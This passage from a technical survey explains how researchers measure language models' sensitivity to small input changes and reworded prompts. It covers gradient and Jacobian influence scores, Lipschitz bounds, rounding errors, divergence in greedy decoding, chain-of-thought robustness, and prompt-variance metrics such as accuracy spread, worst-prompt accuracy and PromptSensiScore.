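
Among confident predictions, a higher score tends to go with a bigger lead, as one would want. Across the diverse prompts, the relationship reverses, and the highest scores go to predictions that spread their probability over many tokens.

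The squared probabilities in the formula explain why. Suppose 1,000 tokens have almost equal probabilities and perpendicular output vectors of length 1. Each token adds about one millionth to the sum, so the norm is about 0.03 and a tolerance of 0.1 gives a radius of 3.2, about 14 times the radius in the three-token example. The distribution as a whole is stable, since no single probability can change much. But the top token's lead is close to zero, so a tiny nudge can change which token comes first and therefore which one greedy decoding returns.

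Liu and colleagues also tested the role of the output vectors. They held the probabilities fixed and moved the vectors of the top token's ten strongest competitors either halfway toward its vector or the same distance away from it. For 90% of prompts, the score rose when the vectors moved closer and fell when they moved away. This confirms that the score depends on the output vectors as well as the probabilities. But they only recalculated the score from its formula, and did not perturb a model to see whether its predictions had become more stable.

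The bound is also limited because it starts at the final hidden state and leaves out the earlier layers. Two prompts can have the same radius even though a typo or paraphrase moves that state ten times as far for one as for the other.

### Prompt quality and worked examples

Liu and colleagues expected good prompts to produce higher scores as well as better answers. They took questions from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and picked those that the model answered poorly or inconsistently. They then revised the instructions and worked examples to raise both accuracy and the bound. They tested the revised prompts on paraphrased questions, reordered examples and similar changes.

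| Hard questions | Accuracy | Mean bound | Worst-case accuracy after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original prompts | 40% | 1,983 | 15% |
| MMLU, revised prompts | 70% | 2,734 | 30% |
| GSM8K, original prompts | 35% | 3,413 | 10% |
| GSM8K, revised prompts | 65% | 6,626 | 45% |

They call these figures illustrative of the trends they observed. The revised prompts were clearly better, but the revisions also aimed to raise accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that raising the bound caused the improvement. The bound also doesn't separate easy questions from hard ones. On MMLU questions that the model answered confidently and correctly about 90% of the time, the mean bound was 772, well below the 1,983 for hard questions with their original prompts.

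A more informative comparison is with prompts chosen to make the correct answer most probable. Liu and colleagues found that these prompts gave 70% accuracy and 40% worst-case accuracy, while optimizing for accuracy and the bound together gave 72% and 65%. If this result holds up, the bound helps find robust prompts that probability alone would miss. So far, the evidence comes from one model with 8 billion parameters.

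Liu and colleagues also tested in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt. In one GSM8K problem, Felix earns $0.25 for each branch he trims and makes $60 from 12 trees, and the model must find the average number of branches he trimmed per tree. With algebraic worked examples, the model correctly answered 20, and the bound was 8.2. When they added the irrelevant remark that Felix works seven days a week, accuracy fell from 100% to zero and the bound rose to 47. Six other combinations of instructions and examples also failed with the remark included. With no examples and an instruction to set up equations, the bound reached 49,450.

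The one prompt that worked therefore had the lowest score of the eight. This might mean that its answer was fragile, but a single problem can't establish that. A simpler explanation for the high scores is that, for GSM8K, Liu and colleagues typically measured just before the final answer, after the model had written out its reasoning. By then the model may already have written the wrong number and only had to copy it. That last step can be very stable even if a small change to the question would have led to different reasoning.

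Another of their tests fits poorly with the idea that good prompts raise the bound. They put 16 different openings before the same continuation and measured how far each opening's meaning was from that of a target opening. The bound rose almost linearly with that distance ($R^2=0.91$), so the openings least related to the target had the highest bounds.

### First-order local influence

The Token Constraint Bound gives one number for a whole prediction. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breach in the Shield*, instead look for the particular embedding values, image pixels or model weights that a prediction depends on most. Let $g$ be the gradient of $-\log P(\hat y)$, where $\hat y$ is the predicted answer, with respect to the chosen values. Their score is

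$$\mathrm{FI} = g^\top G^{-1} g, \qquad G=\sum_y P(y)\,\nabla\log P(y)\,\nabla\log P(y)^\top.$$

$G$ is the Fisher information matrix for those values, and the sum runs over the possible answers, such as the letters A to D. The score is the largest squared change in the log-probability of the predicted answer for a given squared change in the whole distribution.

Dividing by the change in the distribution solves the problem of units, because rescaling a model's embeddings doesn't change its local influence scores. But the score doesn't measure the size of the effect. In the three-token example, the two coordinates of the hidden state have scores of 0.43 and 0.08. If every logit changed a thousandth as fast with the first coordinate, that coordinate's score would still be 0.43.

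The score cannot exceed $(1-P)/P$, where $P$ is the probability of the predicted answer, however large the gradients are. This limit is 0.11 for a prediction with 90% probability and 2.3 for one with 30%. With four answer options and the three colour channels of a pixel, the score usually equals the limit, and all pixels then get the same score. In that case, a useful ranking would have to come from a larger set of answers or from how the software discards small singular values.

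To test the rankings, Dai and colleagues took the 0.1% of embedding dimensions with the highest scores and shifted them in the direction that made the predicted answer less likely. The table gives average accuracy on four MMLU subjects.

| Model | No attack | Random dimensions | Highest gradient norm | Highest local influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 29.0% | 28.8% | 24.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.7% | 76.0% | 62.3% | 60.8% |
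| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.3% | 81.8% | 74.6% | 73.7% |

Sensitivity is evidently concentrated in a few dimensions, since attacking random ones did almost nothing. But attacking dimensions chosen by the plain gradient norm did nearly as much damage as attacking those chosen by the new measure, which added at most 1.5 percentage points.

Results for models that read images follow a similar pattern. For an older model, Qwen-VL, masking the ten highest-scoring pixels cut accuracy at recognizing actions from 81% to 32%, while masking pixels selected by gradient norm cut it to 67%. For the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the two methods differed by only one point. In a case study of one image, asking the model to consider every detail raised the pixel scores, and asking it to focus on the main entities lowered them. Even with the second prompt, masking two pixels led to a wrong answer.

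The measure can also locate sensitive weights. Dai and colleagues report that setting 2–3% of the highest-scoring weights in Qwen2-7B to zero cut performance on MMLU by up to 75%, whereas removing 5% at random often changed almost nothing. They altered the model rather than its prompt, and a weight can matter for every prompt without making the model sensitive to rewording.

### Jacobian Scopes

A user who wants to know why a prompt is fragile may care less about single embedding dimensions than about words. In *Jacobian Scopes*, the influence of the token at position $t$ is

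$$\text{influence}_t = \|v^\top J_t\|,$$

where $J_t$ is the Jacobian of the final hidden state with respect to that token's embedding. The vector $v$ picks out one feature of the prediction, so a single backward pass scores every token in the prompt.

Liu and colleagues propose three choices of $v$. The Semantic Scope uses a token's output vector to measure influence on that token's logit. For example, the word "Columbia" in the prompt scored high when Llama-3.2 described someone as "liberal", as did "the South" when it described someone as "conservative". The Fisher Scope uses the direction in which the whole distribution changes fastest, which suits tasks such as translation, where several next words may be acceptable. The Temperature Scope uses the direction of the hidden state itself. Lengthening the hidden state multiplies all the logits by the same factor, just as lowering the temperature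 does, so this variant shows which tokens make the model more or less certain.

To check the scores, Liu and colleagues replaced the embeddings of the most influential 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how much the correct token's log-probability fell. They tested six models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, one of stories and one of German-to-English translations. The best Scope significantly outperformed the best older gradient method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. An older method did better in one of the remaining two, and the other was inconclusive.

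The margins were often small. For Llama-3.2 1B on the stories, the average change in log-probability was −1.32 with the Fisher Scope, −1.28 with an older method that multiplies each embedding by its gradient, and −0.26 with random tokens. The comparison with random tokens shows that a local derivative can identify words whose removal matters, even though removing a word is a far larger change than the derivative describes.

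This test checks the ranking of tokens within a prompt, not how much the output changes when the prompt is reworded. A word such as "not" should strongly influence the answer, yet replacing it with a synonym might change nothing. Liu and colleagues also found high scores for the earliest tokens in some prompts. They attribute these scores to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.

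### Influence by distance between tokens

The Scopes follow one prediction back through the prompt. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, cover all the predictions in a document by dividing the Jacobian into blocks. Each block links the embedding at position $s$ to the logits at position $t$, and its Frobenius norm measures how strongly the later prediction depends on the earlier token. Adding up a token's blocks and dividing by the total for the document gives its share of the influence:

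$$j_s = \frac{\sum_{t\ge s}\|J_{s\to t}\|_F}{\sum_{s'}\sum_{t\ge s'}\|J_{s'\to t}\|_F}.$$

The number of blocks grows with the square of the document's length, so Maiorca and colleagues estimated the norms with random projections at a sample of output positions. Even this took too much computation to repeat for every transformer in the study, so for most transformers they instead used the gradient of the log-probability of the actual next token.

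With this substitute, they found that influence falls slowly with distance, as a power law with an exponent between about one half and two thirds. A token four times as far back therefore has about 40–50% as much influence. Tokens more than 512 positions back contributed between a fifth and a third of the total influence, and the decline was slower in larger models. An early instruction can therefore still affect predictions hundreds of tokens later, although these results are averages over ordinary documents, not tests of reworded instructions.

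Different models also agree on which tokens matter. Across 16 models from six families, each model's influence profile had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the average profile of the others on the same document, but only 0.03 with the profile for a different document. Much of the pattern therefore comes from the text rather than from the particular model. The similarity between models is to be expected, because Maiorca and colleagues prove that if two models give nearly the same logits, and continue to do so when the embeddings shift slightly, their Jacobians must also be close, provided that neither Jacobian changes too abruptly. The shares in a profile always add up to 1, however, so two models can have identical profiles even if one is ten times as sensitive overall.

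Their check on how abruptly the Jacobian changes is relevant to all the measures here. They shifted one embedding slightly in a random direction and found that the relative change in a block was of the same order as the relative size of the shift, so a 1% shift would change the block by roughly 1%. Swapping one word for another can move an embedding by an amount comparable to its own length. If the pattern extends that far, the Jacobian could change by about as much as its original size, and a derivative taken before the swap would poorly predict the swap's effect.

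### The detached Jacobian

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, uses a Jacobian for a different purpose. Multiplying an ordinary Jacobian by the embeddings doesn't generally reproduce the model's output. Golden's detached Jacobian does reproduce it, as a sum of one matrix per token applied to that token's embedding:

$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+}x_i.$$

Golden obtains these matrices by freezing the nonlinear parts of the calculation at their values for the given prompt. These parts are the attention weights, the normalization scale factors and the nonlinear factor in each activation function. The rest is linear in the embeddings, so differentiating it gives an almost exact reconstruction, with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ at 32-bit precision. The method worked on several model families, including a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

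The Swish activation function shows why this isn't a measure of sensitivity. Swish multiplies $x$ by $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. At $x=2$, the second factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Freezing that factor gives a slope of 0.88, and $0.88\times2$ reproduces the output exactly. But if $x$ rises to 2.1, the factor rises too, and the output grows by 0.109. The frozen slope predicts a rise of only 0.088, while the ordinary derivative, 1.09, correctly predicts 0.109.

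The discrepancy can be much larger in the normalization steps. Doubling a vector before normalization leaves the result essentially unchanged, but if the scale factor is frozen, the result doubles. Golden therefore states that the reconstruction holds only at the original input, not at nearby inputs.

The method helps interpret a single prediction. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few singular directions accounted for most of each matrix. Many of the strongest output directions corresponded to plausible next words such as "most", or to words about bridges and the Golden Gate. A large singular value marks a direction that can contribute strongly to the output with the attention weights and some other terms frozen. In the real model, those terms also change when the input changes, which can strengthen or cancel the effect.

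## How much can a transformer amplify a small change?

A Lipschitz constant covers a whole region of inputs, not just one prompt, so it could in principle guarantee that no small change has a large effect. But the bounds researchers can prove for transformers are usually far too loose to predict what a model does. They also cover only a single prediction, while a model writing a long answer takes each token it writes as input for the next.

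### Limits for one attention block

For each position, an attention block computes a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can read. The weights come from a softmax over scores. Each score is a dot product of two vectors, one computed from the hidden state at the current position and the other from the hidden state at the position being read. A change in a hidden state can therefore alter both the vectors in the average and their weights.

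Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so no single number limits its sensitivity for all inputs. For example, suppose three tokens are represented by the numbers $s$, $-s$ and 0, and all the weight matrices are 1. The last token's attention scores are then all zero, so its output is the average of the three numbers, which is 0. If the last token moves slightly, its output moves $(1+2s^2)/3$ times as far. That factor is 1 when $s=1$ and 67 when $s=10$, and it has no upper limit.

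Language models normalize their hidden states before attention, which keeps the inputs within a fixed range. For bounded inputs, *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier limit on how much attention can amplify a small change, which grows with the square root of the number of tokens. Amplification can grow this way when many positions attend to the same token. If $N$ positions put nearly all their weight on one token, moving it by $\delta$ moves $N$ outputs by about $\delta$ each, a combined change of length $\sqrt{N}\,\delta$.

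The growth can't continue forever in a given model. Bounded inputs produce bounded attention scores, so one token can't keep nearly all the attention weight as the text gets longer. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, derive limits that don't depend on the text's length.

Yudin and colleagues' own limit uses the attention weights that the model actually computes:

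$$\|J_{\text{attn}}\|_2 \le \|W_V\|_2\left(\|P\|_2 + 2\,\|X\|_2^2\,\|A\|_2\,\max_i \left\|\operatorname{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^\top\right\|_2\right).$$

Here $X$ contains the hidden states that enter the block, $W_V$ transforms them before the averaging, and $A$ combines the matrices that produce the scores. Each row $p_i$ of $P$ holds the attention weights for one position. The first term in the brackets covers changes in the vectors with the weights fixed, and the second covers changes in the weights. The last factor is the norm of the softmax Jacobian, and Yudin and colleagues prove that it is at most

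$$p_{(1)}\left(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)}\right),$$

where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest weights in the row. If two tokens have half the weight each, this is 0.5, the highest possible value. If one token has 98% and the next has 1%, it is only 0.03, and if 100 tokens share the weight equally, it is 0.01. Attention weights are therefore most sensitive when two tokens compete closely.

On a large image model, this expression overstated the norm of the softmax Jacobian by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for an earlier formula. The limit for the whole block is looser because it combines the worst case of every factor. In theory, it can grow in proportion to the length of the input. Yudin and colleagues evaluated it on images rather than text, and also turned it into a training penalty.

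### From one block to the whole model

Researchers usually get a limit for a whole network by combining the limits for its parts. Luo and colleagues prove that the constants multiply when one function follows another and add when a network sums two outputs. A transformer adds each block's output to the running vector through a residual connection. If a block has a constant of 2, the block and its residual connection together have a constant of at most 3. The smallest GPT-2 has 24 such blocks, so the limit for the whole stack would be $3^{24}$, or about 280 billion.

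Multiplying the layers' spectral norms gives a valid upper limit on amplification, but the limit is too loose to be useful because successive layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the limit is 100. But the two layers together return every vector unchanged, so the actual amplification factor is 1.

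Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured the difference in two small language models with the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. For $K$ successive steps with Jacobians $J_1,\dots,J_K$, it is

$$\Lambda_K = \frac{1}{K}\ln\left\|J_K J_{K-1}\cdots J_1\right\|_2.$$

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is the average growth rate per step of the small change that grows most. For example, an exponent of 0.58 per layer means that this change becomes about 1.8 times as large per layer on average. The classical Lyapunov exponent is the limit as the number of steps goes to infinity. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, so only the finite-time version makes sense across depth.

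| Model | Layers | Approximate stretch of the whole stack | Approximate product of the layers' separate stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 1,000 | Hundreds of millions |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 1,000 | Tens of trillions |

The figures in the table follow from the exponents Farid reports for the fully trained models. Training made individual layers more sensitive but changed the sensitivity of the whole stack much less, because the most-stretched directions of successive layers became less aligned. Farid used eight prompts of 16 tokens each, so larger models and longer prompts may behave differently. Even the factor of 1,000 may matter less than it seems, because the hidden state also tends to get longer with depth. If it grows as fast as the change does, the relative difference stays the same.

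### Normalization and residual connections

Normalization is one reason why small changes don't explode. The common version, RMSNorm, divides a hidden state $x$ by $r$, the root-mean-square of its entries. Leaving out the learned scale factors, its Jacobian is

$$J_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{r}\left(I-\frac{xx^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right).$$

The matrix in brackets removes any part of the change that points along $x$, and the factor $1/r$ rescales the rest. If earlier blocks have made the hidden state ten times as long, the next block receives a change a tenth as large as it otherwise would. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) therefore describes normalization as counteracting the expansion in other parts of the model. That is true when $r$ is above 1, but when $r$ is below 1, dividing by $r$ makes the change larger.

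Residual connections carry the change past each block, including the part that normalization removes from the block's input. The Jacobian of a block with its residual connection is $I+J_F$, where $J_F$ is the Jacobian of the block alone. If the block multiplies a change in some direction by 0.5, the total factor is 1.5, and if it multiplies the change by −0.5, the total factor is 0.5. So a residual connection raises the theoretical limit on amplification but doesn't always increase the actual change. According to earlier work that Budzinskiy and colleagues cite, removing these connections would make sensitivity fall rapidly with depth, and the model would lose much of its ability to represent differences between inputs.

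Jaca and colleagues measured these effects in a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The attention and feedforward blocks both had spectral norms above 1 in every layer. When they slightly changed one token's starting vector, the difference grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle and shrank in the last few. They found similar results in the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini.

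In the middle layers, the size of the difference was almost exactly proportional to the size of the nudge, with a fitted exponent of 0.993. This supports using derivatives for small nudges within a single forward pass. The proportionality broke down only for the smallest nudges, where the difference stopped shrinking at about 0.0005, the gap between neighbouring 16-bit numbers in the range where most of the model's values lie.

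### Rounding errors

Rounding produces small changes even when nobody edits the prompt. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That order can depend on which other requests a server processes at the same time, so the server may compute slightly different logits for the same prompt.

Budzinskiy and colleagues follow such errors through a transformer and derive a worst-case limit on the error in the final hidden states. The limit depends on the size of the weights and on how fast the running vector grows as blocks add to it. An error of fixed size matters less when the vector is large, because the next normalization step divides both the vector and the error by the vector's size.

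If developers shrink the matrices that write each block's output into the running vector, and the vector shrinks in proportion, the relative error stays the same and the model is no more stable. Experiments with GPT-2 confirmed this. The exception is when rescaling changes how the vector grows, for example because the original embedding starts to dominate the blocks' contributions.

Before taking exponentials in the softmax calculation, software normally subtracts the largest score from every score so that the numbers don't become too large to store. Budzinskiy and colleagues also prove that this step makes the calculation at most four times as sensitive to small errors. Like the limits for attention, this is a worst case and not an estimate of the typical effect.

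### How two answers diverge

Jaca and colleagues also tracked how small changes to a prompt affected whole answers. They added random vectors with a total length of 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the prompt's embeddings, then had the 1.5-billion-parameter model write its reasoning with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so any difference between two answers had to come from the added vectors or from rounding.

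In about 90% of pairs, the two runs began with the same tokens. Their hidden states still differed, but the difference often shrank. Then at some step the runs produced different tokens, and the two texts quickly diverged.

A difference can stay hidden like this because each run looks up the embedding of the token it has just chosen. If both runs choose "therefore", both receive the same vector, however much their logits differed. The texts separate only when the top two tokens have logits so close that the small change reverses their order. Every later prediction then depends on a different text.

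The nudge survives until then because the model keeps reading the prompt through attention. Jaca and colleagues tested this by limiting how many recent tokens the model could read:

- With a limit of one token, nothing could carry the difference forward, and the runs never diverged.
- With a very short window, they diverged almost immediately.
- With a medium window, the runs produced enough identical tokens to push the altered prompt out of view, and they never diverged.
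- With a long window, the prompt stayed in view and the runs diverged after a delay.

This pattern makes it hard to assign a Lyapunov exponent to ordinary text generation. The exponent describes smooth exponential growth, but here the difference stays small or shrinks and then jumps. Jaca and colleagues found that exponential curves generally fit poorly, and concluded that discrete tokens prevent a robust overall estimate. They suggest counting the tokens before the first difference instead.

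Another problem is that the definition requires an infinitely small initial change. With greedy decoding and no exact ties, a small enough change never alters a finite answer. The derivative of the finished text is therefore zero almost everywhere, even if a slightly larger change would produce a completely different text. Any measured growth rate depends on the size of the initial change and the length of the answer.

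A Jacobian for the next token also can't be used to predict whether two tokens will be nearly tied 80 steps later, or what the model will write if their order changes. Small changes to a prompt can therefore lead to very different long answers even when its Jacobian norm is small.

However, two chains of reasoning can use different words and still reach the same answer. Jaca and colleagues compared hidden states and the meanings of sentences, not the correctness of final answers, so their experiment measures sensitivity rather than brittleness. They also made small changes to embeddings instead of rewording prompts, whereas a rewording may change the first token straight away.

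### Feedback without discrete tokens

In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) removed the discrete step of choosing a token and instead fed the model the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The prompt stays fixed, and each new average replaces the last one, so the text doesn't grow. This process is smooth and can be repeated indefinitely, so its Lyapunov exponents are well defined.

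This process sometimes settled into a repeating loop and sometimes became chaotic in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In a chaotic process, tiny differences grow exponentially on average, while the states stay within a limited region and never settle into a cycle. The outcome depended on the temperature and on a fixed vector that Jones added to the hidden states. In one detailed scan of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 30% of the settings met the test for chaos. When Jones followed a random sample of these settings for 100,000 steps, 74% remained chaotic and the rest settled into loops.

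The smooth process also shows that the spectral norm of a one-step Jacobian can greatly overestimate growth over many steps. In another scan of the same model, differences typically grew by a factor of only about 1.35 per step in chaotic settings and died away in periodic ones, even though the typical spectral norm for a single step was about 20 in the chaotic settings and 13 in the periodic ones. As with layers, the direction that one step stretched most was rarely the direction that the next step stretched most.

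Jones then computed norms for several steps at a time, which accounts for the changing directions. In a sample of 24 settings, single-step norms correctly indicated whether differences would grow in the long run in only 13, while norms for blocks of 16 steps did so in 22.

Chaos made runs harder to reproduce. When Jones changed only how the software grouped requests into batches, the text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic runs and 7 of 192 periodic ones, even at 64-bit precision. This doesn't show how often batching would change an ordinary chatbot's output, and Jones stresses that normal generation, with sampled tokens and a growing text, is a different system.

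### Are language models chaotic?

In *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025), Li, Leng and colleagues make the much broader claim that language models are chaotic systems and that their reasoning ability comes from this chaos. They define a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" as the growth rate of a small change between two layers. For the input "Cats are animals", they altered one number in a hidden state of a 14-billion-parameter model and mapped the effect on the next layer. Changes mostly shrank in the early layers and often grew in the later ones.

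Growth from one layer to the next is not enough to make a system chaotic. A function that doubles its input has a positive exponent at every step but is not chaotic. The demonstration also uses only one short sentence and a few altered positions, which is too little to characterize a model.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues set the smallest 5% of values in every layer's output to zero, and accuracy on Chinese multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. They interpret this as sensitivity to initial conditions, but testing that would require changing only the input, and this experiment altered the calculation at every layer. The result shows that small activations affect accuracy, but it doesn't show that tiny changes to a prompt grow exponentially.

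Jaca and colleagues have better evidence, since they followed pairs of complete answers, and they present it more cautiously, as support for the possibility of chaos. They also found that the hidden states revisit similar regions in patterns that resemble those of known chaotic systems. However, they lack a reliable exponent, which is the central test for chaos. A model that decodes greedily and reads only a fixed number of recent tokens also can't be chaotic in the strict sense, because it has a finite number of possible contexts and must eventually repeat one and then continue in a loop. "Sudden divergence after a close choice" describes what they observed more accurately than "chaos" does.

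### Small changes in chains of thought

If a single token can redirect an answer, longer reasoning might be expected to make models less stable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, argue the opposite. They model a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, as a series of hidden states $h_k=f(h_{k-1},x)$, where $x$ represents the prompt. They assume that

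$$\|f(h,x)-f(h',x')\| \le \gamma\|h-h'\| + C\|x-x'\|.$$

The constant $\gamma$ limits how much of a difference passes from one step to the next, and $C$ limits how much the altered prompt adds each time. For a change $\delta$ in the prompt, they derive a limit on the difference after $K$ steps:

$$\|\varepsilon_K\| \le \left(A\gamma^K+\frac{C}{1-\gamma}(1-\gamma^K)\right)\|\delta\|,$$

where $A$ is the largest possible ratio of the difference after the first step to the change in the prompt. They take $\gamma$ to be below 1, so that old differences fade. Since the model reads the altered prompt at every step, the limit never falls to zero, and for very long chains it approaches $C/(1-\gamma)$ times the original change.

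Wang and colleagues' formula implies that more steps raise the limit, although they conclude that more steps lower it. Both versions of the chain start from the same empty state, so the first step can produce a difference of at most $C\|\delta\|$, which means $A$ is at most $C$. With $A=C=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the limit is 1.5 times the original change after one step, 1.75 after two and 1.94 after four, rising toward 2. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think longer chains are more stable, though a rising limit doesn't prove that they are less stable.

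The assumption that $\gamma$ is below 1 is also questionable for written reasoning, because it rules out sudden jumps in the distance between two runs' hidden states. Those states can be almost identical just before the runs choose different tokens and far apart just after.

In experiments separate from the theorem, Wang and colleagues gave four models many different prompts for the same questions and measured how much the final answers varied. Their score is zero if every prompt leads to the same answer and rises as the answers vary more. The table gives the results for MATH, a set of competition problems.

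| Model | Average accuracy | Variation in answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8% | 0.366 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8% | 0.158 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.2% | 0.097 |

The two reasoning models, at the bottom, varied least. They write longer chains, but they are also more accurate, and a model that gets most questions right under every prompt will mostly give the same answers. Wang and colleagues pooled all the models and three datasets and found that variation generally fell as the number of steps rose, although one-step answers were also fairly stable. Stronger models tend to write more steps, so this trend may partly reflect differences between models.

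In a more controlled test, the researchers told the models to reason in a set number of steps, from 1 to 16. Variation fell at first and then levelled off. This is better evidence that extra reasoning helps up to a point, although the models didn't always follow the instruction, so the researchers had to count the actual steps with software.

Answers also varied more when the prompts' embeddings were further apart, with a correlation of 0.62. The variation had a correlation of 0.51 with the length of the embedding vectors and only 0.23 with the length of the final hidden state. The theory predicts that all three correlations are positive, but these figures again pool models that store their vectors at different scales. A model with longer vectors may be less stable for unrelated reasons, such as weaker training.

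## How is variance over reworded prompts measured?

Prompt variance is the variance of a model's output or score over a set of prompts that are worded differently but mean the same thing. Comparing answers across many prompts, as Wang and colleagues did for chains of thought, doesn't require assuming that changes are small or functions are smooth. To measure prompt variance, a researcher chooses which variants to test, what to record about each response and what to average. These choices matter because one common measure can be zero while another is at its maximum for the same responses.

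### The choice of prompts

Any set of variants is a sample of the ways people might word a request. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, define their measures over a probability distribution of equivalent prompts, and note that this distribution is unknown and not uniform. Researchers usually weight every variant in their sample equally. Suppose a model's accuracy is 80% on questions in normal type and 40% on questions in capital letters. With equal weights, the mean is 60% and the standard deviation is 20 points. If only 5% of users type in capitals, the mean is 78% and the standard deviation is about 9 points.

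Sclar, Choi and colleagues (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, 2023) wrote a grammar that generates equivalent prompt layouts by changing separators, spaces, capital letters and option numbering. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (*ProSA*, 2024) wrote 12 prompts by hand in four styles, including role play and emotional appeals. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (*State of What Art?*, 2024) had GPT-3.5 write about 200 paraphrases of each task's instructions, then discarded the 10–16% that a human checker found faulty.

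All three studies changed the template around the questions. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) instead reworded each user request separately. The third rewording of one request is unrelated to the third rewording of another, so a model's average score on "rewording 3" means little, and scores have to be compared within each request first.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all variants of a prompt to share the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. If some variants call for a single letter and others call for step-by-step reasoning, the variance reflects those differences as well as the wording.

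### What to record

Studies most often record whether the model's answer is correct, which measures brittleness directly. But this requires an answer key and misses switches from one wrong answer to another. Recording the answer itself solves both problems. Recording probabilities also reveals shifts that leave the answer unchanged. Liu and Chu, for example, recorded logits under Zhuo and colleagues' 12 templates and found that the template usually affected the logits more than the question did.

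For open-ended requests, researchers can compare the meanings of the replies or have another model score their quality. Zhuo and colleagues used GPT-4 to score the replies, so inconsistency in GPT-4's scoring is part of the variance they measured.

The following example records correctness for four questions under three templates, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Average |
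|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Question 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Question 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 50% | 58% |

### Accuracy by template

The accuracy spread is the gap between the best and worst template, which is 25 points in the example. Sclar and colleagues introduced this measure and FormatSpread, a tool for estimating it. In one classification task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Their best-known result is a 76-point gap for Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model, but the median spread across their tasks and models was 7.5 points with ten layouts per task.

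Adding templates can widen the spread but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 layouts would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Spreads based on different numbers of templates are therefore not comparable.

Chance also inflates the spread. Suppose ten templates are equally good overall, but their results on individual questions vary as much as in the example. Chance alone would produce a spread of about 10 points with 100 questions and about 3 points with 1,000.

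The standard deviation over templates uses every template, not just the two extremes, and doesn't keep growing as researchers add more. It is about 12 points in the example. Mizrahi and colleagues used it to measure how far a model's score with a benchmark's official template is from its average over all the paraphrases. On 7 of 10 simple language tasks, an early open model called Alpaca-13B scored more than one standard deviation above that average with the official template. They tested each paraphrase on only 100 questions, but chance is unlikely to explain all the differences between paraphrases, because these were statistically significant on 21 of 25 tasks.

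They argue that the right summary depends on its purpose. Someone building a product around one carefully chosen template may care most about a model's best score, while average accuracy matters more if the wording will vary. The choice of summary can change which model looks better. On the simple language tasks, models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5, an older Google model, under their best templates but did worse on average.

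### Differences within each question

Accuracy per template doesn't show changes in individual answers that cancel out. In the example, switching from template 2 to template 3 makes the answer to question 2 right and the answer to question 4 wrong, so accuracy stays at 50%.

Cao and colleagues avoid this by taking each question's lowest score across the templates, then averaging those scores. In the example, the model answers only question 1 correctly under every template, so worst-prompt accuracy is 25%, even though no template scores below 50%.

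They applied this to a set of varied user requests, each with its original wording and ten paraphrases. The score was a model's estimated chance of beating GPT-4 Turbo's reply. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29% over all wordings, 9% with the worst wording for each request and 55% with the best. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* cites this 45-point gap. The worst and best wordings were chosen separately for each request, so the gap does not compare two fixed ways of writing prompts. The three Llama models had the same worst wording for only about 2% of requests, so a user could not avoid bad wordings by learning a general list of them.

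Zhuo and colleagues instead compare every pair of prompts for the same question. Their PromptSensiScore (PSS) is

$$\mathrm{PSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a<b}\left|Y_{ia}-Y_{ib}\right|,$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $n$ is the number of prompts and $Y_{ia}$ is the score on question $i$ under prompt $a$. If answers are simply right or wrong, PSS is the probability that two different prompts, picked at random, disagree on whether the model gets a random question right. In the example, two of the three pairs disagree for questions 2 and 4, and none do for questions 1 and 3, so PSS is 0.33.

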